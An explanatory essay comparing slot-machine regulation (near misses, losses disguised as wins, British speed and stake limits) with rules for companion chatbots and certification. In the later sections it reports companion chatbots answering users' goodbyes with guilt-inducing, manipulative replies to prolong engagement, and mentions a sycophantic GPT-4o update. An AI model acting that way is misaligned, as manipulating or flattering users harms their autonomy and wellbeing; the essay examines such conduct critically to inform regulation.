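### Schüll's argument and the industry's reply

In *Addiction by Design*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll argues that slot machines can harm people while working exactly as approved. She describes how the industry shapes game algorithms, seating, casino layouts and access to cash in order to maximise "time on device". Many of the gamblers she writes about play to lose themselves in the machine. If so, certifying that the machine gives them a fair chance of winning does little for them.

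A high RTP can make this problem worse. The best-paying version of Lobstermania, for example, makes the same money last almost four times as long as the worst-paying one does. A regulator concerned with value for money would prefer that version, but one concerned with time on device might not.

The casino industry denies that gaming machines are to blame for addiction. The American Gaming Association's *Taking the Mystery Out of the Machine* says no research has linked them to higher addiction rates. The association's members profit from the machines, so its summary of the research needs checking against the experiments.

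In *“Deceptive” Slots*, two former Michigan gaming regulators, Leen and Nelson (2007), make a better case against regulating design. They argue that lights, sounds and randomly occurring near misses are entertainment, and that regulators have no more business controlling them than the colour of a casino's carpet. They would have regulators act only if a machine led a reasonable player to believe something untrue. One of their examples is a bonus wheel with 22 equal segments, whose top prize came up far less than one time in 22. Gamblers sued the manufacturer and lost, on the grounds that a reasonable player would understand that the wheel only displayed a result.

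That ruling holds players to a high standard. A wheel with 22 equal segments appears to give each segment an equal chance, and Nevada requires a card game on a machine to match the real odds or disclose the difference. Leen and Nelson's argument is stronger for features that give no false information, such as music. Even then, it depends on the assumption that a feature can do harm only by deceiving someone.

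Experiments support part of Schüll's argument. In a 2003 study that Harrigan cites, Côté and colleagues had people play a video lottery terminal, which is similar to a slot machine. During a long losing run, some players saw near wins, and they played about a third more games than those who did not. Because near wins were the difference between the groups, the result is good evidence that they can prolong play.

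Harrigan reports that Ghezzi and colleagues ran three other experiments and concluded that the effect of near misses on prolonging play was either elusive or overstated. But their participants played for points instead of money, and in two of the experiments they won 40 percent of the time, much more often than on a real slot machine. Another researcher suggested that near misses stop working when there are too many of them, because players start to ignore them.

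A related feature is the loss disguised as a win. Suppose a player bets one credit on each of 20 lines and one line pays five credits. The machine plays a cheerful tune even though the player has lost 15 credits. Nguyen, in *Regulatory Measures and Consumer Protection in Electronic Gambling*, cites a review in which five studies of such losses found that players overestimated how often they had won.

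None of this proves that slot machines cause addiction, since people already prone to addiction may seek out the machines. But a regulator doesn't have to settle that question before acting on a feature that misleads players about their losses.

### Britain's rules on speed, features and stakes

Britain has gone further than Nevada in turning such concerns into specific rules. The 2.5-second minimum for online slot games, which Stakelogic broke, took effect in October 2021, along with bans on automatic play and on features that speed up the game or give players the illusion of control. The rules also forbid celebrating a payout equal to or less than the stake. In January 2025 the Gambling Commission extended much of this to other online casino games, most of which must now last at least five seconds.

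Stake limits for online slots followed in 2025, at £5 a spin from April and £2 for players aged 18 to 24 from May. Games must be at least 2.5 seconds apart, so a player can make at most 1,440 spins an hour. On a game with an RTP of 95 percent, the limits cap the average loss at £360 an hour, or £144 for the younger group, as in the table above. Those are still large sums, but no such ceiling existed before the rules.

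The Gambling Commission later concluded that the 2021 changes had made slot play less intense, with no sign that players had raised their stakes to compensate. That is encouraging, but intensity of play is only an indirect measure of harm, because a gambler who loses money more slowly may still lose more than they can afford.

These rules are also easy to test. A tester can time a spin, or bet 20 credits, force a payout of five and listen for a winning tune. Yet Britain leaves much of this testing to the gaming companies, and one of them, Stakelogic, missed breaches for years. Outside laboratories could take over the work at little extra cost, since they already play the games.

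### From near misses to long goodbyes

Schüll sees the same techniques in software unrelated to betting. In a California trial, a lawyer accused Meta and Google of designing their apps to behave like "digital casinos". Schüll told Michigan Public (2026) that such features act as a superglue, keeping people spending time and money on an app.

A companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, can try to prolong a conversation when the user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that roughly two in five drew a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty about leaving. In experiments, the most effective tactics increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by a factor of up to 14.

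Such a reply resembles a near miss because it keeps people engaged just when they might stop. But a chatbot can do this in words, which Leen and Nelson's test treats more strictly. They saw nothing deceptive in flashing symbols but would object to a scrolling message that read "Oh! You almost got the bonus!" By the same reasoning, a regulator should be more suspicious of a companion chatbot that claims it will be lonely than of one with a pleasant voice.

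It is harder to show that chatbots make people dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to finish lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

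A trial could separate the two by randomly giving some users a version that doesn't try to prolong conversations. Developers already run A/B tests of this kind, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A regulator could require a developer to measure loneliness and time spent as well as users' approval, and to report results for the heaviest users separately, because an average can hide a large change among a few people. If all users started with the same amount of time, and 2 percent of them doubled it while the rest did not change, the average would rise by only 2 percent.

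### What the companion chatbot laws require

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, but neither law requires laboratory testing before release. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs that a user is considering suicide or self-harm and referring that user to crisis services. The chatbot must also tell users that it is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

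California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish the details on its website. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many times they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue.

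An earlier version of the California bill was much closer to gaming regulation. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to spend more time chatting. It would also have required regular outside audits. The legislature removed both requirements before passing the bill.

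The final law is easier to follow because a company can program a reminder every three hours and an inspector can check it with a clock. But a companion could comply by giving every reminder on time and handling every mention of suicide correctly, and still make users feel guilty whenever they tried to leave. Similarly, a slot machine with ten near misses for every jackpot symbol complies with Nevada's law.

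A legislature could add a rule against manipulative goodbyes without first defining dependence. A laboratory could end 1,000 test conversations and count the replies that used a tactic from a published list. If it found none, it could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 3 in 1,000. The list would soon need revising, because companies would look for tactics that were not on it. Still, counting tactics is far easier than measuring general harmlessness, which has no agreed specification.

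### When a certificate makes people less careful

A certificate can mislead people even if it is accurate. Suppose an uncertified companion chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations about health. A new version halves that rate and earns a certificate. If its users feel reassured and ask it about their health three times as often, the number of dangerous answers rises by half. Unless the extra conversations replaced something more dangerous, the public is worse off even though each conversation is safer.

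No evidence yet shows how much less careful users would be with a certified chatbot, but research on websites shows that a weak certificate can mislead. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared sites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that did not. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, judged by problems such as spam and harmful downloads. TRUSTe's requirements were lenient, and dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than famous sites did. Sites with a seal from a stricter programme, BBBOnLine, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

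A chatbot regulator should expect the companies that most need to reassure customers to be the keenest applicants. A strict standard would exclude the bad ones, but a lenient one, such as a certificate for displaying reminders on time, would give the maker of a manipulative companion chatbot an official endorsement to show customers.

A regulator could also test the certificate's wording before adopting it, by showing it to 1,000 people and asking what they think it covers. If 400 of them believed that a certificate for accurate answers also meant the chatbot was not habit-forming, the regulator would have to reword the certificate or start testing whether the chatbot is habit-forming.
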